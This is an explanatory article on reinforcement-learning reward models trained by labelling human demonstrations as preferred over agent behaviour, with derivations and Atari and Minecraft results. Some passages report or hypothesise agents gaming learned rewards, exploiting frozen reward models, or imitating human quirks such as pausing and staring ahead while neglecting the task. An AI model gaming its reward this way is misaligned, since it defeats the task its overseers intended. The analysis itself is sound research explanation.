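# Rewards learned by preferring demonstrations to agent behaviour: do they capture the task or the demonstrator's manner?

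## How are preferences inferred from demonstrations without asking anyone?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. For a board game, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a win. For most tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula, so researchers train a second network, a reward model, to score behaviour, and the agent learns to maximise those scores.

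Training a reward model requires examples of better and worse behaviour, and judging examples takes people's time. One alternative is to use demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or other expert doing the task. The method assumes that whatever the demonstrator did is better than whatever the agent did, so it can produce thousands of training labels without anyone looking at the behaviour. However, each label only records who produced the behaviour. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to score how well the task was done, or only how closely the behaviour resembles the demonstrator's.

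### Chopping trees in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and build things. MineRL, a research project, uses it to train agents, and one of its standard tasks is chopping trees. According to MineRL's *General Information* page, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe, sees the game as an image of 64 by 64 pixels, gets a reward of 1 for each log, and stops at 64 logs.

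The reward for chopping trees is easy to write down because the game counts the logs, which makes the task a useful test for learned rewards. Researchers can hide the count from the agent, train it on a reward model's scores, and then use the count to measure how well it did. Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *DIP-RL* (Demonstration-Inferred Preference Reinforcement Learning). They doubled the image to 128 by 128 pixels, capped the task at 4 logs, started every attempt in identical surroundings and recorded 25 human demonstrations. They also cut the controls down to attacking, jumping, moving forward or back, and nudging the camera, because the full set of 8,641 button combinations was too much for the agent to learn from so little data.

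The reward model compares pairs of clips, which are short segments cut from a demonstration or from the agent's play. This use of clips goes back to work with human judges, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the pair equal or decline to compare it. Meanwhile, the agent trained on scores from a reward model fitted to these answers, and its newer behaviour supplied the next clips.

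### From a comparison to a reward

The reward model assigns a score to each moment of a clip. Write R(A) for the sum of the scores over clip A. To get from sums to preferences, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating ratings from pairwise contests:

P(A is better than B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Dividing through by exp(R(A)) gives the same thing in a form that is easier to read:

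P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

So only the difference between the two sums matters. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win. The zero point of the scores is therefore arbitrary, since adding 5 to every moment's score doesn't change how two clips of equal length compare. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of zero before using them to train the agent.

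Training then consists of lowering the cross-entropy loss. For a single labelled pair, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the clip with the "better" label:

loss = −log P(preferred clip is better than the other)

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the three moments of a demonstration clip 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, and the three moments of an agent's clip 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The sums are 2.0 and 0.5, a difference of 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, that the demonstration is better. If the demonstration is labelled as better, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the agent's clip were labelled as better instead, the model would have given that label a probability of only 0.18, and the loss would be about 1.70.

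Each update adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two sums has size 1 − P, which in the example is 0.18 when the model's prediction matches the label and 0.82 when it doesn't. Pairs that the model already gets right therefore change it little. The calculation is the same whether a person watched both clips and chose between them or a rule filled in the label.

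### The DIP-RL loop

DIP-RL fills in the answer by rule. Before the loop starts, Novoseller and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each game image into a short list of numbers so that the other networks have less to digest. About a tenth of its training images come from the tree-chopping demonstrations and the rest from recordings of people looking for caves. After that the program repeats these steps:

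1. The agent plays under its current policy, and the program stores what it observed and did.
2. The program picks a clip from the human demonstrations and a clip from the agent's stored play.
3. It adds the pair to the training data with the label "the demonstration is better". This is an inferred preference, as no one has judged the pair.
4. It updates the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs gathered so far.
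5. It trains the agent to get higher scores from the reward model. The training batches mix the agent's own play with demonstration data in fixed proportions, and the newest version of the reward model scores each batch afresh.
6. The agent, now somewhat changed, plays again and supplies new clips for step 2.

The run covered 800,000 steps in the game. For step 5, the team used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. Any similar algorithm that can learn from stored experience would work.

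Because step 3 always labels the demonstration as preferred, the model can always lower the loss by increasing the difference in predicted reward between demonstrations and agent clips. In the example above, increasing the difference from 1.5 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, and increasing it to 6 lowers the loss to about 0.002. With human judges, ties and disagreements would eventually limit the difference. Novoseller and colleagues had to limit it by penalising large weights in the reward network and large predicted rewards, and they report that training was unstable without these penalties.

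They also mention that a person could label the demonstration-agent pairs instead. In their experiments nobody did.

### Why skip the human judge?

Researchers infer preferences from demonstrations partly because human judges are slow. In Christiano and colleagues' work, contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips, and each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour. At that rate, their full schedule of 6,800 labels for one game takes about nine hours of watching clips under two seconds long. Each answer also provides only one bit of information if the judge has to choose a side.

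The other reason is that at the start of training both clips in a pair show the agent flailing, which leaves a person little to judge. Their answer on whether spinning on the spot is better than staring at the ground can't convey much about chopping trees. Ibarz and colleagues met the same difficulty in Atari games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In a large share of pairs neither clip contained any points, so the only possible answer was a tie. Novoseller and colleagues hypothesise that pairing a demonstration with an agent clip helps because the demonstration should be clearly preferable from the start of training.

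It is a sensible hypothesis about the beginning of training. It is less obviously one about the end.

### Other versions of the rule

The rule is older than DIP-RL, and its versions differ a good deal in what they label as worse than the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues used the most cautious version. Their agents learned nine Atari games from demonstrations and from judged comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the true game score replaced the human judge. Before any reward learning, the agent learned to copy the demonstrations. The researchers let this initial policy play, cut its play into clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds), and sent 500 pairs of clips to the judge. In some experiments, they then matched each of the 1,000 clips in those pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration clip as better, which produced 1,000 labels without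 asking the judge.

Only this first batch was labelled automatically, so the demonstrations were never compared with the later, better agent, and the 6,300 judged comparisons that followed could correct errors in the automatic labels. The reward model's loss also allowed for some wrong labels by assuming that one answer in ten was random. However, the losing clips came from an agent that had already been trained to imitate the demonstrator. They were presumably better than an untrained agent's clips, which made it somewhat riskier to assume that the demonstration was always better.

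Three years later a team called NotYourRL dropped the judge altogether. It was competing in MineRL BASALT, a 2021 contest with four Minecraft tasks, among them finding a cave and building a waterfall, for which the organisers supplied demonstrations and a description in English but no reward. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, record that the team had planned to follow the Atari method and ran short of time. It labelled clips by three rules instead:

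- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
- A clip from the agent beats a clip from a policy that acts at random.
- A clip from later in an episode beats one from earlier in it.

The third rule is based on a guess that most of the reward comes near the end of an attempt. That is plausible for building a waterfall, which appears late, but it would be a poor guess for chopping trees, since an agent that collects logs at a steady pace earns as much in the first minute as in the last. DIP-RL credits NotYourRL with the idea of always preferring the demonstration, and kept only the first rule.

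Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, used another combination of automatic rankings as a first stage of robot learning, before asking people anything. They trained a policy to copy the demonstrations, ran it with different amounts of random action, and ranked the less random runs above the more random ones. They ranked every demonstration above every run. They simulated the runs with a learned model of the environment's dynamics instead of carrying them out in the real environment.

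The rule remains in use. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, rank successful demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour, present and future, and rank failed demonstrations below it. They also replace the single pair with a contest against the whole field. The model must pick the demonstration out of a set that contains it and every agent clip:

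P(demonstration) = exp(R(demonstration)) / (exp(R(demonstration)) + the sum of exp(R) over all agent clips)

(The original has an extra constant for how reliable the feedback is, set to 1 here.) To reach the same probability, a demonstration needs a larger lead over the agent clips than in the pairwise version. With the sums from the earlier example, a demonstration at 2.0 had a probability of 0.82 against one agent clip at 0.5, but it has only 0.31 against ten such clips, so training with this loss makes the gap much wider.

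Brown and colleagues mention an exception in a footnote. In Cliffwalking, one of their test environments, the agent's own attempts could easily be as bad as the failed demonstrations, so they stopped ranking agent behaviour above the failures there to avoid false labels. They made no matching exception at the top of the ranking, for agent attempts that are as good as the successful demonstrations.

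In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) set out to learn a reward for placing large chip components from finished layouts made with an expert's help. They assumed an order in which the components were placed, so they could treat each layout as a series of moves. One of their two methods labels every expert move as better than a random legal position for the same component, without using the agent's behaviour in the comparison. Most of these labels are probably right, because experts have reasons for where they put things. But a random position is easy to improve on, and there may well be another good position among the legal ones.

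### Two relatives that use the same data

Other methods use the same two sets of data, demonstrations and agent behaviour, without framing them as preferences. The simplest is SQIL (soft Q imitation learning; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), which doesn't use a reward model. It loads the demonstrations into the agent's memory with a reward of 1 for every step, gives every step the agent takes a reward of 0, and draws half of each training batch from each set. The agent learns to do what the demonstrator did and to return to situations like those in the demonstrations when it strays.

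Reddy and colleagues identify a problem with giving a reward of 0 to everything the agent does. Once the agent begins to act like the expert, its memory fills with expert-like steps that have a reward of 0, and the average reward for behaving well falls. The half-and-half batches keep this average from falling below one half at the default setting, and Reddy and colleagues report no harm in practice if training stops once the loss has settled. Novoseller and colleagues hoped that DIP-RL would do better, because a reward model gives graded scores and could in principle score the agent highly when it plays well. It may do better, but the labels that train the reward model also rank the agent's good play below the demonstrations.

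The second relative is adversarial imitation, whose best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains a discriminator, a classifier D that takes a situation s and an action a and returns a probability that they came from the expert. In the form most later papers use, such as *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), the discriminator's weights change so as to maximise

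the average of log D(s, a) over demonstrations + the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over agent behaviour

and the agent's reward is

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

The agent earns more when it fools the discriminator. Its reward is about 0.11 if the discriminator puts the chance of "expert" at 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.9. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes training as a repeating loop of letting the agent act and storing the results, updating the discriminator, and updating the agent. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which introduced the method, swaps the labels, so the discriminator's output D is high for the agent and the agent tries to make log D small. This matters when comparing formulas across papers. According to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the discriminator's raw output approximates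 the logarithm of how often the expert does something relative to how often the agent does it, and the common variants compute the reward by applying different functions to that number.

GAIL is quite close to DIP-RL. GAIL classifies single moments while DIP-RL compares sums over clips, but both reward whatever separates the demonstrations from the agent's current behaviour, and both keep updating as the agent changes. Ibarz and colleagues note the similarity to GAIL when they describe their automatic labels. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) makes it formal. In its framework, a reward learner is trained to satisfy a list of rankings while a policy is trained to maximise the reward, and GAIL is the case where the list has a single entry, "expert above agent".

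The aims differ, though, and so does what should count as a fault. Ho and Ermon want the agent to do the same things as the expert, equally often, and they prove that their objective measures the distance between the two patterns of behaviour. If the expert habitually jumps while walking to the next tree, an agent that picks up the jumping is a better imitation. Novoseller and colleagues want to learn the unknown reward that the demonstrators were pursuing. For them the jumping is irrelevant, and a reward model that rewards it has learned the wrong thing, even though every label followed the rule.

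Early in training, it is reasonable to label every demonstrator clip as better than the agent clip it is paired with. The human demonstrators always collected all the available logs, while the new agent presses buttons more or less at random. But the demonstrators are only better on average, and each label applies to a pair of clips that may last a second or two. One clip may show a demonstrator walking between trees while the other shows the agent cutting through a trunk, by luck at first and by skill later on. The rule still labels the walking as better, and such pairs become more common as the agent improves. Nobody has checked the individual pairs, so nobody knows how many labels are wrong about the chopping, although every label correctly identifies the demonstrator's clip. It is therefore unclear whether the reward model learns to recognise good chopping or to recognise the demonstrator.

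## What does the label "demonstration beats agent" teach a reward model?

With enough data, the best-fitting reward for a clip is the logarithm of the ratio of how often such a clip appears in the demonstrations to how often it appears in the agent's play. Whether anyone chopped a tree in the clip affects its reward only through those two frequencies.

### Deriving the ideal reward

Write p(x) for the probability that a random demonstration clip is x, and q(x) for the probability that a random clip of the agent's play is x. The rule pairs a demonstration clip x with an agent clip y and always declares x the winner, so training minimises

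the average of −log σ(r(x) − r(y)), with x from p and y from q

Here r is the reward model's score for a whole clip, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula in shorter notation.

To find the best r, imagine that someone shuffles each pair and hides the label. An observer sees clips a and b and knows that one came from each source, but not which. Either a is the demonstration and b is the agent's clip, which happens in proportion to p(a)q(b), or it is the other way round, in proportion to p(b)q(a). So

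P(a is the demonstration) = p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a))

Dividing through by p(a)q(b) and taking logarithms turns this into

P(a is the demonstration) = σ( log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)) )

No model can do better on average than to predict these probabilities, because cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The reward model's prediction for the same pair is σ(r(a) − r(b)). The two agree on every pair if

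r(x) = log(p(x)/q(x)) + c

where c is any constant, and no other r makes them agree.

As a check, suppose clip a makes up 6% of demonstration clips and 2% of agent clips, while clip b makes up 3% of each. The first formula gives 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0006) = 0.75. The ideal rewards are log 3 ≈ 1.10 for a and 0 for b, and σ(1.10) is also 0.75.

The result is well known under other names. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves it for a family of losses in which a model must pick out one "positive" example from among "negatives". With a single negative, their loss is the one above. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) had already shown that the ideal score stays proportional to the same ratio however many negatives there are. The ideal reward is therefore the same when a demonstration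 is compared with every agent clip at once, as Brown, Ek and Mullins do.

The constant c is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because it adds the same amount to each. If the agent can influence when an attempt ends, a positive constant encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop. In the simulated walking tasks in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, an attempt ends when the robot falls over. A reward that was always positive did much better on these tasks than the alternatives, apparently because it rewarded the robot for staying upright rather than for imitating. The advantage disappeared in experiments that corrected for the length of attempts.

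### The same target as GAIL

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out the ideal discriminator for a network that generates images, and the result carries over directly to GAIL. For each x, the discriminator maximises p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)), and a little calculus puts the maximum at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The odds of "expert" against "agent" are then D(x)/(1 − D(x)) = p(x)/q(x). So the log-odds of the ideal GAIL discriminator are log(p(x)/q(x)), which is the ideal reward from the comparisons with c set to 0. This supports the similarity to GAIL that Ibarz and colleagues noted, because the two ideal targets are the same when only their automatic labels are used.

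The correspondence is even closer for one variant of Goodfellow's method. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) proposes a discriminator that compares a real image with a fake one and estimates the probability that the real one is more realistic. Its loss is −log σ(C(real) − C(fake)), where C is the network's raw score. If demonstrations replace real images and agent behaviour replaces fake ones, this is the loss that DIP-RL minimises on every pair, so the same network could be called a preference model or a discriminator.

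The rewards the agent receives can still differ. With an ideal discriminator, GAIL's usual reward is log(1 + p/q), which is always positive, while the plain log-ratio is negative for anything the agent does more often than the demonstrator. Both rise with p/q, so they rank any two single moments the same way, but they can rank behaviour differently once rewards are summed over many moments. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses the log-odds as the reward, which brings its method even closer than GAIL to the comparison rule.

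Maximising this reward pushes an agent towards imitation. If q describes the agent's current behaviour, its average reward is the average of log(p/q) over that behaviour. This is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The average reward is never above zero and reaches zero only when q equals p. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* notes that this measure penalises an agent much more for doing things the expert never does than for leaving out some of what the expert does, and that GAIL's usual reward lacks this asymmetry. An agent that found a quicker way to fell a tree would lose reward for using it if no demonstrator had done so.

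### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes unlimited data. DIP-RL had only 25 demonstrations, and a large network could learn to recognise those particular recordings. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* reports that the discriminators that worked best on human demonstrations had smaller networks and stronger complexity penalties than those that worked best on demonstrations from another program, and suggests that the quirks of human play are easier to overfit.

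It also supposes a model flexible enough to represent the log-ratio, and a score for the clip as a whole. The reward models in question score single moments and add them up. In one simple case nothing is lost by this. Suppose that the demonstrator and the agent both choose each action a from the current situation s alone. The probability of a clip is then the probability of its first situation, times the probabilities of the actions, times the probabilities of the game's responses. The game responds to both players in the same way, so its terms cancel:

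log(p(clip)/q(clip)) = log(p(s₁)/q(s₁)) + the sum over steps of log(π_demo(a|s)/π_agent(a|s))

where π_demo and π_agent are the two policies. Apart from the first term, which concerns where the clip begins, each step's score measures how much more readily the demonstrator would press those buttons in that situation than the agent would.

People don't choose from the current situation alone, though. They pause, remember and follow plans, so a sum over moments can only approximate the ideal. The learned reward also depends on the network's inputs. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues receives the screen but not the actions, so it can reward a habit in the demonstrator's actions only if the habit shows on the screen.

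The last assumption is that the two sources overlap. If some kind of clip occurs only in demonstrations, its ratio is infinite and its ideal reward has no upper limit. This is close to normal with game images, because two clips are almost never identical pixel by pixel. It is probably part of why Novoseller and colleagues needed penalties on large rewards to keep training stable. The penalties hold the scores below the ideal values, so the derivation shows the direction in which the labels push a real reward model but doesn't predict the exact scores.

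### A worked example

Suppose each clip has just two properties: whether it succeeds at the task, and whether it shows a recognisably human style, such as smooth camera movement. Within each source, the two are independent, so knowing whether a clip succeeded doesn't help predict its style. The probabilities of the two properties then multiply, and their log-ratios add.

The demonstrations succeed 95% of the time and show the style 90% of the time. An early agent succeeds 5% of the time and shows the style 10% of the time. A success contributes log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to the ideal reward, and a failure contributes log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94. Success therefore contributes 5.89 more than failure. By the same calculation, showing the style contributes 4.39 more than not showing it.

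Later in training, the agent succeeds 90% of the time but still shows the style only 10% of the time. A success now contributes log(0.95/0.90), or 0.05, and a failure contributes log(0.05/0.10), or −0.69, so success is worth 0.75 more than failure. Style is still worth 4.39, because its frequency hasn't changed in either the demonstrations or the agent's clips. The table gives the ideal reward for each kind of clip, with plain failure set to zero. Its last column covers a reward model trained on an even mixture of early and later agent clips.

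| Clip | Early agent | Later agent | Half early, half later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure without the style | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure with the style | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Success without the style | 5.89 | 0.75 | 3.04 |
| Success with the style | 10.28 | 5.14 | 7.44 |

At the start, the reward model correctly ranks a plain success above a stylish failure. Against the later agent, it ranks the stylish failure higher by a wide margin. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once the agent's success rate passes 19%, when the agent still fails most of the time. The reward for success falls to zero when the agent matches the demonstrators' 95% success rate. If the agent succeeded 99% of the time, success would be worth −1.65, so the ideal reward would favour failing.

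A reward model that already uses style gains little accuracy on these labels by also using the task. With ties split evenly, a model that uses only style correctly ranks the demonstration above the later agent's behaviour in 90% of pairs. A model that uses only the task does so in 52.5%, barely better than chance. The ideal model, which uses both, reaches 90.45%, less than half a percentage point more than style alone.

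Habits that only weakly separate people from agents can add up to a large difference in score, so the argument doesn't need a single habit that separates them nine times out of ten, which may sound contrived. Suppose ten independent habits each appear in 60% of demonstration clips and 40% of agent clips. Each habit raises a clip's score by only 0.81, but a clip with all ten scores 8.1 higher than a clip with none, which is more than success added even against the early agent. Real habits tend to go together, so the true total would be smaller. But a habit can show at every step of a clip, whereas collecting a log takes a moment.

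### Can the agent copy the style?

If the agent can adopt the style, the problem partly corrects itself. The agent earns more by adopting it, so its new clips show the style more often, and the style becomes weaker evidence of who was playing. The reward for style falls to 2.20 once half of the agent's clips show it and to zero at 90%, leaving only the 0.75 for success. The agent then had no lasting need to copy the camera movement, though learning to do so may have taken little extra training.

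But the reward for success disappears by the same process. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the ideal discriminator assigns a probability of one half to everything once the generated data match the real data, and Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward for this reason. The discriminator can guide an agent while both are changing, but in the ideal case its final version would give a new agent trained from scratch the same reward for everything.

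Sometimes the agent can't copy the demonstrator's style. Novoseller and colleagues let their agent turn the camera only by a single fixed increment, so if the demonstrators played with an ordinary mouse, their camera movements would distinguish them from the agent however well it learned to play. The agent may also start in different conditions or have a different body. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* describes tasks in which a simulated hand opens a door or hammers a nail. The people who recorded the demonstrations could end an attempt when they judged the task complete, but the agent's attempts always ran for 200 steps. The researchers note that the agent may therefore have been unable to reach the same situations equally often, which forces the learning algorithm to compromise.

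If nothing the agent does affects how often it shows the style, a permanent style reward adds the same amount to every plan on average. The 0.75 for success still decides between plans, although it is a faint signal among swings of 4.39. The style reward does harm when the agent can get a little more of the style by giving up some of the task. In the example, the later agent would lose 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.67 per clip, by abandoning the task altogether, and would gain 0.70 by raising its style from 10% to 26%. An agent whose camera jerks when it turns might manage that by staring straight ahead, which looks human. The reward model would eventually respond to the new failures by raising the reward for success, and the agent might go back to chopping, or alternate between chopping and staring.

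### Keeping old clips in the comparison

The agent distribution q depends on which clips the researchers keep. If half of them still come from the early phase, the agent's average success rate in the training data is 47.5% instead of 90%, and success is worth about 3.0 again. This improvement requires only extra storage. It may be one reason why the experiments in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* went best when the discriminator drew its negative examples from the largest possible store of past behaviour, though the study didn't test that explanation.

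Even with the old clips, however, a stylish failure still scores higher than a plain success, 4.39 against 3.04. The old clips also slow the correction described above, because the early ones without the style stay in the data after the agent has learned to copy it.

Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled only the agent's initial play, so the value of success in those labels stayed at the level set by the first batch. In the example, that would be 5.89. Their initial agent had already practised copying the demonstrations, though, so the values of success and style would presumably both have been lower.

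### When manner is part of what people want

People often care how a task gets done, though so far style has meant something nobody asked for. Someone who shows a household robot how to put away glasses presumably wants it to be gentle, even if a rougher robot would also get every glass into the cupboard. Fu and colleagues give socially acceptable behaviour as an example of something hard to write down as a reward. Novoseller and colleagues justify learning from demonstrations partly on the grounds that demonstrations may carry people's preferences for "how a task should be performed". In such cases, a reward model that scored only the outcome would be faulty.

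Other habits are plainly unwanted. Human demonstrators sometimes stop to think about their next action, and in the recordings these pauses look like decisions to do nothing. If the demonstrators stand still in 20% of clips and the agent in 1%, a clip of standing still earns log 20, or about 3.0, from that property alone. An agent could learn to pause, and so look more human, without using the pause to think.

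Even when people want the demonstrator's manner, the log-ratio rewards it by the wrong amount. The reward for gentleness depends on how much rarer it is in the agent's behaviour than in the demonstrations, not on how much the owner of the glasses cares about it. If the agent is clumsy but diligent, gentleness earns a large reward and putting the glasses away earns a small one. If the agent is gentle but lazy, the rewards are reversed, even though the owner wants the same thing in both cases.

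### Why the labels can't settle which features matter

Two people might chop trees in exactly the same way, jumping as they walk from one tree to the next. The first jumps out of habit and doesn't care whether the agent does, while the second wants the agent to jump too. Their recordings are identical, so p, the labels and the best-fitting reward are also identical. More recordings wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show which person wants the agent to jump.

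Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat each kind of data as a function of the true reward. If two rewards would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. The paper works out which rewards can't be distinguished for several kinds of data.

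Skalse and colleagues prove that a human judge's comparisons can determine the reward of every possible step. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of clips of every length, and a judge who makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, often when two clips are nearly equal in value and rarely when one is much better. The pattern of mistakes then reveals the size of each gap in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes. Comparisons without mistakes reveal only the order of the clips.

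Inferred preferences have the same form as this kind of data and are fitted with the same formula, but they contain no mistakes by a judge. The label favours the demonstration every time, whether the demonstration is much better than the agent's clip, slightly better or worse. As the derivation showed, the size of the gaps in the fitted reward comes from how often each kind of clip appears in the two sources, and doesn't measure how much better anyone thinks one clip is than another.

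Another of their results is that anything computed from a source of data is at least as ambiguous as the source. A program computes the inferred labels from the demonstrations and the agent's play, and the agent's play depends on the demonstrator's wishes only through the demonstrations. So the labels can't contain more information about those wishes than the demonstrations do, though converting the demonstrations into thousands of comparisons may make learning easier.

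The theory is more encouraging about demonstrations than the two tree-choppers suggest. Suppose demonstrators choose actions by a known, fixed formula that makes better actions more likely. Skalse and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity about the reward is then mostly harmless. For example, two rewards that fit the demonstrations might differ in that one adds a bonus for each step towards a tree and a penalty for each step away. The bonuses and penalties balance out in the long run, so the best behaviour is the same under both rewards. Any reward that fits the demonstrations would then do for training an agent in the same environment.

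This argument depends largely on the known rule. The rule implies that a person who jumps 90% of the time must get something out of jumping, so using it means assuming from the start that habits reflect wishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely follow such rules, and they leave the case where the assumed rule is wrong to later work. The log-ratio reward uses no such rule. It compares the demonstrator with whatever the agent is doing at the time, so its values shift during training even though the demonstrator's wishes don't change.

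Separating the task from the manner requires information or assumptions beyond the labels. A person could compare a success that lacks the demonstrator's manner with a failure that has it, which the two tree-choppers might well judge differently. Recording several people would reduce the influence of any one person's habits, but not of habits they share or those that come with using a mouse. Researchers can also restrict what the reward model may depend on. Fu and colleagues found that when their learned reward could depend on actions, it sometimes only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert, and it failed when the environment changed. When they let it depend only on the situation, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depended only on the situation and the environment contained no randomness. For chopping trees, this restriction would prevent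 the model from directly rewarding the way someone presses buttons, but the researcher would have to know beforehand that the buttons don't matter.

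## What happened when agents were trained this way?

Agents trained on inferred preferences have learned to play Atari games, chop trees and operate simulated robot arms. It is less clear whether the labels taught them the task, because researchers usually measured how well the agent did and rarely checked what the reward model was rewarding. An agent that copies a good demonstrator will also do well at the task, so a high score could come from a reward for the task or from a reward for resembling the demonstrator.

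### Nine Atari games

In the most thorough test, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games with and without automatic labels, for 50 million steps each, and repeated every setting three times. The full schedule used 1,000 automatic labels and 6,800 judged ones. The shorter schedules cut both numbers by the same factor, so automatic labels always made up about 13% of the total. The experiment therefore can't show what effect a larger share would have had.

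The table compares average scores for the demonstrator, agents trained with both kinds of label, and agents trained by the same algorithm with the true score as their reward. The last column gives the effect of adding the automatic labels to the judged ones.

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with both kinds of label | Agent given the true score | Effect of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | Helped |
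| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Helped |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | Helped |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Hurt |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | No significant difference |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | No significant difference |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | No significant difference |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | No significant difference |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | No significant difference |

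The labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore, most clearly in Private Eye. With judged comparisons alone, the agent did worse there than one that simply copied the demonstrator, probably because so many of the judged pairs were ties. The automatic labels gave the reward model clear preferences to learn from, since they marked the screens the demonstrator reached as better than those the initial agent reached. This is useful guidance in a game where most of the difficulty is getting to the right place, but it would be just as useful if the reward model had learned only to recognise the demonstrator's route.

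In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks in a wall. Skilled players dig a tunnel through one side so the ball gets behind the wall and clears bricks by itself. The demonstrator never did this, and Ibarz and colleagues blame the harm on these poor demonstrations. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Breakout scores depend heavily on whether an agent happens to discover tunnelling, and with three runs per setting, one lucky run can change the average a lot. Without any demonstrations, agents averaged 100 points with 6,800 judged labels and only 40 with 3,400.

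The demonstrator was also poor at Pong, losing by eight points on average, and at the driving game Enduro, where every trained agent did better. The automatic labels did no noticeable harm in either game, probably because most of them were true even though the demonstrator was weak. The clips they marked as worse all came from the initial agent, which had only been trained to copy the demonstrator and presumably played worse. Most of the labels were probably true in Breakout too. The trouble there may have been that none of them concerned tunnelling, so they could only add weight to ordinary play.

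Ibarz and colleagues also plotted the learned reward against the true score. They had trained these reward models on both automatic and judged labels, and in most games the learned reward followed the score reasonably well, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps (although agents later exploited frozen copies of the reward models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). A small share of automatic labels evidently needn't spoil a reward model. But the plots show the most successful run for each game. A judge with access to the score also supplied 87% of the labels, so the plots don't show what a reward model would have learned from the automatic labels alone.

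The team also asked the judge to compare pairs in which both clips came from the demonstrations. A model can't rank such a pair by recognising who was playing, so these labels should push it towards the task. They made no difference to performance, perhaps because the judge was also comparing pairs of agent clips, which can't be ranked by player either, so there may have been little left to gain.

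### The blanked-out score

Atari games display the score on the screen, and a reward model could learn to read it. Ibarz and colleagues prevented this by blacking out the score in both the demonstrations and the agent's observations. When the two black patches were accidentally slightly misaligned at one point, the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

This accident concerned the policy learner, DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), not the reward model. DQfD learns which button to press partly by imitating the demonstrator. Presumably it had associated the demonstrator's choices with images that had the patch in one position, and those choices didn't transfer when the patch moved. The team tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and strengthening regularisation, but every attempt made performance significantly worse.

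Ibarz and colleagues don't report how the mismatch affected the reward model. In principle, a model trained on automatic labels is even more vulnerable to this kind of error. If the patch sits in one place in every demonstration and in another in every agent clip, the model can predict every label from the patch's position alone. The judged labels would be unaffected, because both clips in a judged pair come from the agent.

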